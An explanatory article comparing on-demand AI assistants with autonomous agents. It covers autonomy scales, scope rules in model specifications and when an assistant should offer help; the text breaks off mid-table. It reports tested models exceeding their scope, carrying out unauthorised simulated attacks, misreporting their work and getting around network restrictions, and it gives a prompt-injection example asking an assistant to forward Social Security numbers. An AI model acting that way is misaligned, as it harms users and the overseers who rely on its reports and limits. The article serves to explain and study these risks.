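# Copilot-style AI assistants: the user holds the plan and the assistant acts on request

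## What is a copilot-style assistant?

A copilot-style assistant is an AI system that leaves the planning to its user and acts only when the user calls on it. For example, it might suggest the rest of a line of code that a programmer has half typed, or summarize a long email thread when a manager asks. In both cases, the user decides what to do and what comes next. A plainer name for this design is an on-demand assistant.

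The counterpart of a copilot-style assistant is the autonomous agent, an AI system that takes a goal, makes its own plan and carries out many steps without a separate request for each. If a user asks why sales fell in the spring, an agent will choose the spreadsheets, analyze the data and write the memo. The same technology can support both designs. Developers choose how much to leave to the user, and that choice affects how much control the user keeps, which mistakes go uncaught, who is responsible for them and whether the user stays good at the work.

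### From language model to agent

Both designs usually use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a user types a question, the model produces a likely continuation one piece at a time, and further training makes that continuation read as an answer. The model produces only text, so on its own it can write an email but cannot send it.

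A tool is software that lets the system do something outside the conversation, such as fetch a web page, run code or click a button. The developers describe the available tools in the model's input. When the model's output contains a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. One pass is enough to look something up and answer. If the program repeats this process until the model's output marks the task as finished, the model's output also determines the next step each time, and the system can work through a long task by itself.

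Researchers disagree about where in this progression the word "agent" starts to apply. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use it for any software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within some environment. By that definition, an on-demand assistant is an agent with little autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reserve the word for software that can make plans to fit its circumstances, in surroundings it cannot fully predict. They also note that people in the field apply the term to everything from a single prompt and response to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Readers therefore learn little about a product from the word "agent" alone and have to rely mostly on the adjective "autonomous".

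### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed a system to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is how well the system performs, which researchers mostly measure as accuracy on benchmark tasks. A very capable system can have almost no autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. A less capable system can also run unattended if its job is simple and well defined.

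Scholars generally understand agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have agency in that sense. Feng and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating any impetus for an action as an intention. They count a system as having agency if it can form such an impetus and carry out the action. In practice, this depends heavily on the tools the system can use. A system that can call only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. A system that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

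An on-demand assistant is therefore not necessarily a weak or unfinished agent. A developer can build one with the strongest model available and have it act only when the user asks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability influences autonomy. Poor capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, since few people would leave a system alone with a long task that it usually fails. But a developer can still choose to give a capable system little autonomy.

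### Five roles for the user

Since autonomy depends on how involved the user is, Feng and colleagues sort systems by five user roles, from the operator, who runs everything, to the observer, who can only watch. Planning is a theme in all five. A plan here means the steps chosen to reach the user's goal and their order.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene |
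|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, with the system doing subtasks on request | Calls on the system, or approves its suggestion, before it does anything |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent together | Both, often in parallel | Edits the plan and the agent's work; takes over any task at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which asks for the user's views | Mostly the agent | Comments, answers questions, pauses the agent and requests changes; may have no way to take over directly |
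| 4. Approver | The agent, which shows the plan but seeks no feedback on it | The agent | Sets in advance which actions need approval; approves or rejects them; supplies passwords and the like |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Reads the activity log; can switch everything off |

A user in the operator role works with an on-demand assistant. Users in the consultant, approver and observer roles work with autonomous agents, because the system makes the plan. The collaborator role combines the two, since the user and the agent draft the plan together and split the tasks. Unlike an on-demand assistant, the collaborator's agent may be too busy with its own tasks to help when the user wants it.

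The roles in the middle are easiest to tell apart when something goes wrong or needs deciding. Suppose the agent is gathering research articles and finds one behind a paywall. It tells a collaborator, who decides whether the article is worth the trouble. It asks an approver for login details wherever it finds a login screen, and ignores whatever it still cannot open. It doesn't ask an observer anything, and keeps trying other routes or changes its approach. When settling the format of a report, the agent may ask a consultant what the report should contain, but it asks an approver to accept or reject a choice it has already made, such as a casual document in bullet points.

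### The same task with an operator and with an observer

Feng and colleagues use the same example task for all five levels. A user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Only the user's role changes from level to level. At every level, the model can navigate a graphical interface about as well as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent of 2025, has tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and works on an ordinary computer that it shares with the user.

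The user is the operator, so she breaks the question into parts herself. She decides to read published reports before working with data and opens a search engine, where the assistant suggests queries about the use of generative AI in the United States. As she reads a report, she can get a summary of it with a click or a keyboard shortcut. When a concept looks worth pursuing, she highlights it, and the assistant searches the web for related literature and presents what it finds. Later she chooses some datasets, downloads them, and opens a code editor to transform and chart them. The assistant offers to complete her code as she works.

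When the user is an observer, she submits the question and the agent does everything else. It drafts a plan, starts reading the literature and revises the plan as it meets findings and obstacles, keeping notes in a running document. It generates research questions from this reading and reworks them after reading more. To answer some of them, it downloads datasets from government agencies and earlier economics papers, then writes code for the analysis and charts. It adds the results to the running document, which it rewrites and formats over several rounds into a formal report. The user can read the activity log throughout, but she cannot comment on the work, correct it or redirect the agent. Her only control is an emergency off-switch that stops all of the agent's activity.

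Feng and colleagues offer these sketches to illustrate each level. They did not run the versions against each other, so the example cannot show which report would be more accurate or take less time. It does show who decides which data sources to trust. The operator decides when she downloads one dataset and leaves another. The observer's agent decides for her, and she learns what it chose only if she checks the log or the final report. Feng and colleagues argue, but do not test, that the operator role suits people who are learning a skill and expert work in which mistakes have legal consequences.

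The example also shows that the definition's boundary is unclear. The user holds the plan, but even a small request leaves some planning to the assistant. "Find literature on this" does not specify which terms to search, which results to open or when to stop. Feng and colleagues list the boundary between long-term and short-term planning as an open question. A workable reading is that the user holds the plan for her own goal, while the assistant may order the steps within a single request. The size of the request then matters a great deal. Someone who asks for the whole report in one sentence, and gets it, has handed over the plan, regardless of what the maker calls the product.

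Decisions that depend on the user's preferences raise a similar difficulty. An assistant at the operator level is supposed to pause and leave these decisions to the user. But summarising a report means leaving most of it out, and what to leave out depends partly on what the reader cares about. Feng and colleagues also leave open how a system could reliably detect such decisions. In practice, an on-demand assistant will make some small choices of taste for the user, who is protected because she sees the result before she builds on it.

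### Assistants that wait and assistants that suggest

On-demand assistants at the operator level come in two kinds. The first responds only when the user types a question or presses a button. The second also follows what the user is doing and may suggest things unasked, but it carries out a suggestion only if the user agrees. The search queries in the example came from an assistant of the second kind.

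Both variants meet Feng and colleagues' condition for the level, that the user request or approve every action before the assistant takes it. An unrequested suggestion is a proposal, meaning output that changes nothing in the user's document until she accepts it, though it may interrupt her and influence what she does next.

Code completion seems like a borderline case because suggestions appear as the programmer types, without a request in words. Feng and colleagues count typing code as one way of summoning the assistant, and it is simplest to do the same, treating the typing as the request and the completed line as the proposal.

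A suggesting assistant can look like an agent that works under an approver, since both may show a box with yes and no options. The agent shows its box, called an approval prompt, when it reaches a step in its own plan and needs permission to continue. An operator can ignore an assistant's suggestion and carry on with her own work without losing anything, but if an approver ignores an approval prompt, that part of the task waits, because the agent was doing it.

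### Other scales of automation

Ladders of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. The ten-level scale named after them, which ends in full automation, became the standard model for such ladders.

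The same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worked on something very close to the on-demand design in those years. Nobody then knew how to build a fully autonomous undersea robot, so the researchers favoured adding modest computer aid to the machines and leaving at least the higher-level planning to the operator. In one system under development, the operator recorded a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, saved it and ran it by pressing a button. The arm removed the nut, and the computer returned control to the operator. An operator who disliked what the arm was doing could pull on the control stick or press stop.

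Critics later found a single scale of automation too coarse. One refinement, which Sheridan co-authored, divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant that writes a summary on request automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice of action to the user. Sheridan remarked with some concern in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

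Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face define the levels of their scale by what the system controls. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output selects between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The fourth is the multi-step agent, in which the model's output determines which step to take and whether to continue, as in the loop of tool calls described earlier. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build systems at the fifth level. They base this on a review of products and earlier research, and on reasoning about the values at stake at each level. They did not measure how often harm occurs.

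The two recent scales can classify the same product differently. Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the system controls, so a summary button, which displays text, is at a different level from a chat panel that calls a tool to search the web. Feng and colleagues rank systems by the user's role and place both at the operator level, because both wait for the user. An agent that runs the whole loop but must ask before every step is a multi-step agent on the first scale and a system with low autonomy on the second. The scale of user roles is better for describing what the user controls, while the scale of system control is more useful for judging how much a system could do if it failed to ask.

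### "Copilot" as a brand

Microsoft now uses the name "Copilot" for products that go beyond the copilot-style design. Techzine's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork takes on multi-step AI automation* reports that before the 2026 additions, Copilot concentrated on jobs such as drafting emails and summarising documents, and a person still had to combine the results. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Introduces 'Copilot Cowork' To Add Agentic AI* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that Cowork "turns your request into a plan and executes it" across the user's apps and files. Cowork is an autonomous agent, but users can review its actions at checkpoints, approve changes and pause the work, which puts the user closer to the consultant and approver roles than to the observer role.

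Moore (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* that Cowork became generally available in June. A larger overhaul followed in September. Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade*, described it as turning Copilot from an assistant into "a persistent workplace agent", and The News International's *Microsoft overhauls Copilot with natural-language coding and autonomous AI agents* (2026) mentions agents that keep working on delegated tasks while the user is offline. In November, Spataro (2026) presented Copilot features, including one named Autopilot, in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* on Microsoft's own blog.

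GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, extends the name in the same way, calling its Copilot coding agent "our asynchronous, autonomous background agent" (GitHub, 2025). A programmer can call on it by mentioning @copilot in a comment on a pull request (a set of code changes proposed for review). The agent then opens a second pull request with its own changes and asks for a review. The original pull request stays unchanged until the programmer merges the second one into it.

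Like an on-demand assistant, that arrangement starts with a request and ends with a proposal, but the agent is autonomous because it chooses the steps in between. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how the cloud agent can research a body of code, create a plan and make the changes before any pull request exists. The same documentation distinguishes the cloud agent from the "agent mode" in the programmer's editor, one of several modes that such products offer.

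Feng and colleagues classified systems by their public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, GitHub's Copilot agent at the consultant level, and OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, at the collaborator level. Microsoft's 2026 releases have made the operator classification out of date for much of what the company sells as Copilot, so a classification has to specify a particular feature and date.

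Feng and colleagues propose a test for cases where the documentation leaves a system's autonomy level in doubt. An evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the system on benchmark tasks with no user involved. If it reaches the mark, it counts as level 5. If not, a user begins to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving feedback, and then by doing progressively more until the system passes. The amount of help it needs determines the level. Feng and colleagues firmly separate autonomy from capability, but their test can confuse the two. It would assign the same level to a system that needs help because its developers built it to wait for a person and to one that is too weak to finish alone. An evaluator who wants to know the design also has to record whether the system stopped to hand a decision to the user or went ahead and failed.

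## How does it act only on request?

A language model does nothing between requests. The ordinary software around it, such as a code editor or a chat window, waits for the user to do something that counts as a request, then sends text to the model. Once the reply comes back, the software waits for the user again.

Suppose a programmer maintains the code for an online shop. One of her tests, a short piece of code that checks whether another piece works, adds up three items at $0.10 each and passes only if the total is exactly 0.30. The test fails because her program stores prices in a binary format that cannot represent 0.10 exactly, so the total comes out as 0.30000000000000004. She selects the test in her editor and types "fix this test".

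### From trigger to proposal

Her selection and message together are the trigger. Other triggers give the assistant more or less information. When a programmer is typing, the assistant has only the code and the cursor position. A command on selected text, such as "explain" or "shorten", identifies both the text and the kind of help wanted. A chat message can state a goal but may not specify which files the assistant should work on. The scope of a request is the set of actions it covers, explicitly or by clear implication. Typing has a very narrow scope, usually the next few words or lines, while a chat message can cover almost anything.

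Next, the editor gathers context, because the model works only from the text the editor gives it. Here that might be the selected test, the error message, the function that adds up the prices and the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. The application sets each message's role, so the model cannot give itself a new request by producing text that looks like one from the user.

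The assistant can also lose context. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the program shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know what remains. If our programmer wrote "leave the pricing code alone" an hour ago, that sentence may no longer be in the model's input.

If the model needs tools to answer, the loop of tool calls described earlier runs within this one request. To fix the test, the model might open the pricing function in one round, run the test in another and write the change in a third. The editor then shows her the proposed change, typically with the old lines next to the new ones.

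She can accept the fix, reject it or edit it first, and her file changes only if she accepts. The editor then waits for her next request, even if the fix was wrong or the test fails again next week.

The user starts each cycle, and the model's output normally determines when it ends. A developer can force an earlier stop by limiting the output length or the available tools. Without such limits, an assistant that acts only on request could still do far more than the user expected before waiting for the next request.

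### What counts as a request

The context often contains sentences that look like instructions. Our programmer's file might include an old comment, perhaps written by a colleague, that reads "rewrite this module to use cents", though the programmer has not asked for that change today. Under the 2025 Model Spec, quoted text, files and tool outputs have no authority of their own. The assistant can use them as information but should not follow instructions in them unless someone with authority tells it to.

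OpenAI illustrates the danger with a user who pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward any matches to a stranger. The assistant should draft the summary, point out the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the assistant starts searching the mailbox.

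The opposite problem is a request with no instruction in it. People paste only an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code with its failed tests, hoping for a fix. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out the likely intent. "On request" therefore has to include requests the assistant infers from the input, and the assistant can infer one the user didn't make.

### One model, several modes

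A coding assistant can offer very different amounts of autonomy with the same model, because the surrounding program controls which tools the model can call and what happens to its output. Coding assistants commonly have modes for questions, edits, plans and agent work. Names and defaults vary between products, but the basic designs look like this.

| Mode | Result of "fix this test" | What can change without a further yes |
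|---|---|---|
| Question | An explanation of the rounding problem, perhaps with a line to copy | Nothing in the files |
| Edit | A change to the test or the pricing function | Nothing, unless the user has chosen to apply edits automatically |
| Plan | A list of the files to change and the order of the steps | Nothing in the files until the user starts the work |
| Agent | Edits and test runs, repeated until the test passes | Whatever the settings allow, often files in the project; other steps may bring up an approval prompt |

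In question mode, the program can withhold the tool that writes files, which prevents the model from changing the code. In agent mode the tool is available, so the program's permissions and the model's training have to keep the work within what the user requested. In plan mode, the assistant drafts the steps without changing any files. A programmer who accepts that draft without reading it has let the assistant decide the plan.

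A single setting can remove the proposal from the cycle. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT is working with the user's coding app, and the user has chosen to have code applied automatically. The user asks it to fix a memory leak, a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs. The change appears directly in the editor, and OpenAI counts this as correct behaviour because the product's design had already set the scope. The arrangement meets Feng and colleagues' condition for the operator level because the user still requested the action, though she now reviews the change after it is made.

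A mode that leaves files alone can still do harm. OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive data as a side effect, meaning a consequence beyond the result the user asked for. In one example, a user gives his income and Social Security number and asks whether he qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that recommends checking eligibility by opening a web address with both numbers written into it. Opening that address could expose the numbers, even though the user only asked a question.

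### The developers' written rules

When the program leaves room for the model to act, the developer has to train the model to stay within the request. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way. The company usually writes the Spec to be zero to three months ahead of its models.

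The October 2025 version had a detailed rule on scope, under which the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant had to stay within that scope even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it could not finish the task within the scope, or a wider one would give a much better result, it had to say so and seek approval. OpenAI also wanted every scope to include a time limit, after which the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new one.

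OpenAI separated thinking about the user's larger aims from acting on them. If someone is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own. By the same reasoning, an assistant fixing our programmer's test could mention that the whole module handles money badly, but not start rebuilding it.

Under the rule on side effects, the assistant was supposed to prefer actions that caused little disruption and were easy to reverse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe him from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the model answer, the assistant offers to show him the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup or doing a trial run.

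When a request is unclear, OpenAI recommended that the assistant make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask a question where appropriate. When the assistant can act in the world, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible effects of a misunderstanding. But OpenAI also told it to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. The company warned that too many confirmations could train users to click yes to everything.

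OpenAI published a reorganised version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's changelog, the new version has clearer guidance on authorisation and treats control of side effects as a user-level principle. In 2025 it was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. If the levels work as they did then, a user can now explicitly tell the assistant to be less careful about side effects.

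The change may matter little in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so the examples teach little about hard cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

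Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has a similar role in training the company's Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, arguing that rules cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when applied rigidly. It concedes that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and favours them where errors would be severe. It wants Claude to attend to people's deeper interests and intentions, which it distinguishes from naive instruction-following. But it ranks human oversight above helpfulness, so Claude should not undermine a properly authorised person who tells it to stop an action, even if it is confident in its own judgement.

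Both companies now ask their assistants to judge what the user means. An on-demand assistant that reads "fix this test" literally may change the test and leave a fault in the shop's code. One that reads the request more broadly is more likely to find the real fault, but also more likely to do work that nobody wanted.

### How far does "fix this test" go?

Our programmer's test has at least three plausible fixes. The assistant could change one line of the test to accept any total within a tiny margin of 0.30. It could change one line of the pricing function to round the total to two decimal places. Or it could rewrite the module to store every price as a whole number of cents, which would remove the cause but affect every function that handles a price and perhaps the saved orders.

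Feng and colleagues leave open where the user's long-term planning ends and the assistant's short-term planning begins. The number of steps is not enough to draw that boundary. To add the rounding line, the assistant may have to open two files, run the test, trace the total and run the test again, and few programmers would want to approve each step. Deleting the test takes one step and makes the failure disappear, but hardly anyone would call that a fix. The number of changed lines is a better guide, but it also fails here because the two small fixes are the same size and affect the shop's code very differently.

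A more useful boundary is whether a step commits the user to something outside the request. Opening files and running the test normally commit her to nothing, and adding the rounding line commits her to very little. The rewrite determines how the rest of her program will represent money, and she will have to plan later work around it. She should therefore decide whether to do it, even if the assistant could finish it in ten seconds. If she asks for it, the assistant can work out the order in which to change the functions.

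This boundary depends on facts that the assistant may not have. The user might be planning to replace the module next week, or another team's software might rely on it, so a step that looks self-contained within one file can commit her to a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 account of the Model Spec that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what she will do with the result.

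Feng and colleagues also leave open how an assistant can reliably detect a choice that depends on the user's preferences. A partial method might be for the assistant to draft several fixes and run the shop's test on each. If they all pass but change different things, someone has to choose between them by preference. The method fails when the model comes up with only one fix, or when the fixes differ in a way that matters only to someone who knows the business.

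Earlier remarks can sometimes be enough to show what the user wants. Infobae describes an example in the 2026 Model Spec in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. If our programmer said yesterday that she was moving the shop to whole cents, the assistant has a good reason to suggest the rewrite. The old comment in her file is weaker evidence, since she may not agree with it or even know it is there.

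When the context doesn't show what the user wants, the assistant can make a wrong guess easy to correct. It could propose the rounding line, say that it assumed prices would stay in dollars, and mention the rewrite in a sentence. If she wanted the rewrite, she can ask for it in one more request. If the assistant started with the rewrite and she wanted the line, she would have to read or discard a large change.

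Choosing between the two one-line fixes is harder. Loosening the test follows her words more literally and is easy to undo, but it weakens a check she may have made strict on purpose. A small edit can therefore involve a choice that belongs to the user, and here it is worth interrupting her to ask, "Should the total be exact, or is a tiny difference acceptable?"

An on-demand assistant doesn't need to detect these choices as reliably as an autonomous agent does. If it misses one, the mistake is in a proposal that she can still reject. An agent that misses the same choice may loosen the test, see it pass and build the next five steps on the result. This argument is based on how the two designs work and assumes that she reads the proposal, an assumption that a later section examines.

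### Measuring overreach

A system overreaches when it acts beyond the scope of the request. To measure this, an evaluator gives the system a task with a known scope, records what it does and counts the runs in which it exceeds that scope. "Fix this test" would make a poor test item, because two reasonable judges could disagree about whether a rewrite is in scope. Evaluators get clearer results when they write the limits into the request, although real requests seldom state them.

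The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such a list in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rates at which three OpenAI models carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on.

| Model | Runs with a completed, unauthorised attack |
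|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued attacking simulated targets after the instructions had explicitly stated that anything not listed was out of scope. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified an action as out of scope and then justified it anyway, for instance by claiming that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. The lack of a prohibition doesn't justify an action, because a scope lists what the system may do.

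AISI measured these rates without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. The 2025 Model Spec had told models to act as if side effects were real even when they seemed to be in a test, so this awareness would not excuse the behaviour under OpenAI's rules. The tests concerned agents carrying out long cyber tasks, so they cannot show how often an assistant in edit mode changes a second function when the user asked about one. They also did not compare the two designs.

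There is little public evidence on everyday overreach. In March 2026 OpenAI released a small set of tests designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, but these tests cover only text conversations. OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agentic settings, where the model uses tools to act. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* identifies a similar gap in the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's published report on the model's testing. The card covers actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should.

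An assistant can also keep its rate of overreach low by doing very little. One that answers every request with a question never exceeds its scope, but nobody would want to use it. Evaluators therefore need to count unfinished work too.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this trade-off in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work.

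During testing, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also sometimes turned to external tools or services when this could be unsafe. But it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

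The press accounts don't give the frequency of these failures, and AISI's percentages came from the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the two can't be compared. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around network restrictions during training, involved a third model. The decision to pause the release still shows that OpenAI treated staying within scope as a condition of release, and that a newer model can be worse at it than its predecessor.

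An on-demand design would have contained some of these failures better than others. A model that continues without permission can do little damage to files in a question mode that has no tool for changing them. Inaccurate reporting is harder to contain. Mint describes the model failing to report accurately what it had and had not done, and a user who relies on the assistant's summary of a change could be misled in any mode. Our programmer is safer if her editor finds the changed lines itself by comparing the old and new files, because she can then check the assistant's account against them.

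## Should it offer help unasked?

An assistant that does only what the user requests can still offer help between requests. If it never does, the user gets help only with the problems she notices, but if it offers too often, she spends her time dismissing offers. Studies of programmers since 2024 suggest that people welcome an occasional offer at a natural break in their work and dislike frequent ones. Software designers were debating whether to offer unrequested help long before these studies.

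### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand some of the work to agents. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe interfaces in which the user points at things on the screen, acts in small reversible steps and sees each result at once. His FilmFinder showed films as dots on a chart of year against popularity, and the user narrowed them down with sliders. He wanted software to be predictable because he thought people who feel in control will take responsibility for what they do with it.

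Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted programs that learn a user's habits and take the initiative. She argued that computers had become so complex, and their new users had so little training, that people would have to delegate work to software. She also pointed out that a good interface doesn't make anyone want to do a job, and said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

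Her examples included two different kinds of initiative. When a user opened an email, the Remembrance Agent brought up earlier messages from the same person, which might remind him that he had never replied. Kasbah's agents bought and sold things, so a student could tell one to sell a CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9. The Remembrance Agent only showed the user information, as an assistant that makes suggestions does today, while a Kasbah agent haggled on its own as its owner did something else.

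The two speakers disagreed less than the title implies. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She had deliberately worked on problems where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm. Shneiderman accepted clever adaptation below the surface, like the controls that adjust a car's engine, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. But he thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" weakened people's sense of responsibility. Neither presented a trial comparing the two approaches, and Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

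### A rule for when to speak up

Two years later, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a way to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

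Call that probability p. Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1, called a utility, to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. With only two options, acting and doing nothing, there are four utilities. The expected value of an option is p times its utility if the user has the goal, plus (1 − p) times its utility if she does not. The system should act when acting has the higher expected value. Setting the two expected values equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

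p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The benefit of acting is how much better it is than doing nothing when the user has the goal, and the harm is how much worse it is when she does not.

Asking the user first is a third option, and it adds two more utilities. Suppose an email proposes lunch on Thursday, and the outcomes have these invented values:

| What the system does | User wants an appointment | User does not |
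|---|---|---|
| Acts: creates the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Offers to create it | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the assistant does nothing, the outcome is still worth 0.4 to a user who wants the appointment, because she can enter it herself. A welcome offer is worth slightly less than the finished appointment because she has to say yes, and an unwelcome offer briefly distracts her.

Compared with doing nothing, offering has a harm of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a benefit of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the threshold for offering is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Compared with offering, acting has a harm of 0.8 and a benefit of only 0.1, so the threshold for acting is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. The system should therefore stay quiet when p is below 0.29, offer when it is between 0.29 and 0.89, and act above that. If it couldn't ask, it should act from 0.625 upwards, so in many cases it can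 ask instead of acting on a fairly weak guess.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, and that inaction does more harm when she is in a hurry. Both effects also change the threshold for offering help. If an unwanted offer is worth only 0.5 to a user who is concentrating, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.5. If she is rushed, and doing nothing when she wants the appointment is worth 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

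A quick way to ask for help also reduces the need to offer it, provided that the user knows she needs help. If she can get the appointment with one click on an icon, doing nothing might be worth 0.85 when she wants it, and offering is then better only when p is above 0.8.

LookOut let users enter their own utilities or just set the two thresholds. Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when an email was long, so the program waited longer before offering it.

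### What it costs to give up acting

An on-demand assistant never acts on its own guess, however high p is. This rules out the top row of the table, so the assistant can only offer help or do nothing.

With the invented values, this makes no difference until p exceeds 0.89. At 0.95, acting would be worth 0.95 and offering 0.895, a loss of 0.055. Even when the system is certain, the loss is only 0.1. These losses can add up over many requests, though. Few people would want to approve every message a spam filter removes, and being asked two hundred times a week would be worse than getting the spam.

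Giving up an option can improve the expected result only when the probabilities or utilities are wrong. Suppose the system estimates p at 0.95, but in such cases users want the appointment only 60% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.6 and offering 0.86, so acting on the wrong estimate loses 0.26. That is nearly five times what the assistant loses by offering when the estimate is correct.

Asking first also helps more when an unwanted action would do more damage. An unwanted calendar entry is easy to delete, but an unwanted payment may not be easy to reverse. If the scale allows negative values and the unwanted action is worth −10, acting is better than offering only when p is above 0.99. Very few estimates of what a person wants deserve that much confidence, so in such cases a user loses very little by insisting on being asked.

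Some assistants never offer help unasked. This is slightly better than offering when p is low, but it can be much worse when p is high. At p = 0.6, staying silent is worth 0.64 and offering is worth 0.86.

### Experiments with programmers

The values above are invented. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how unasked offers affect people using language models. Much of this work is about programming, because the assistant has access to what the user is working on in the code editor.

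Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write Python for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open, copy or ignore. Suggestions came after five seconds without activity, at most once every 20 seconds, or immediately when a program failed. Each student tried one of three versions of the suggesting assistant. The second could also preview a suggestion as an edit to the code. The third made more suggestions, waited only five seconds between them and had less guidance on what to suggest.

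| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
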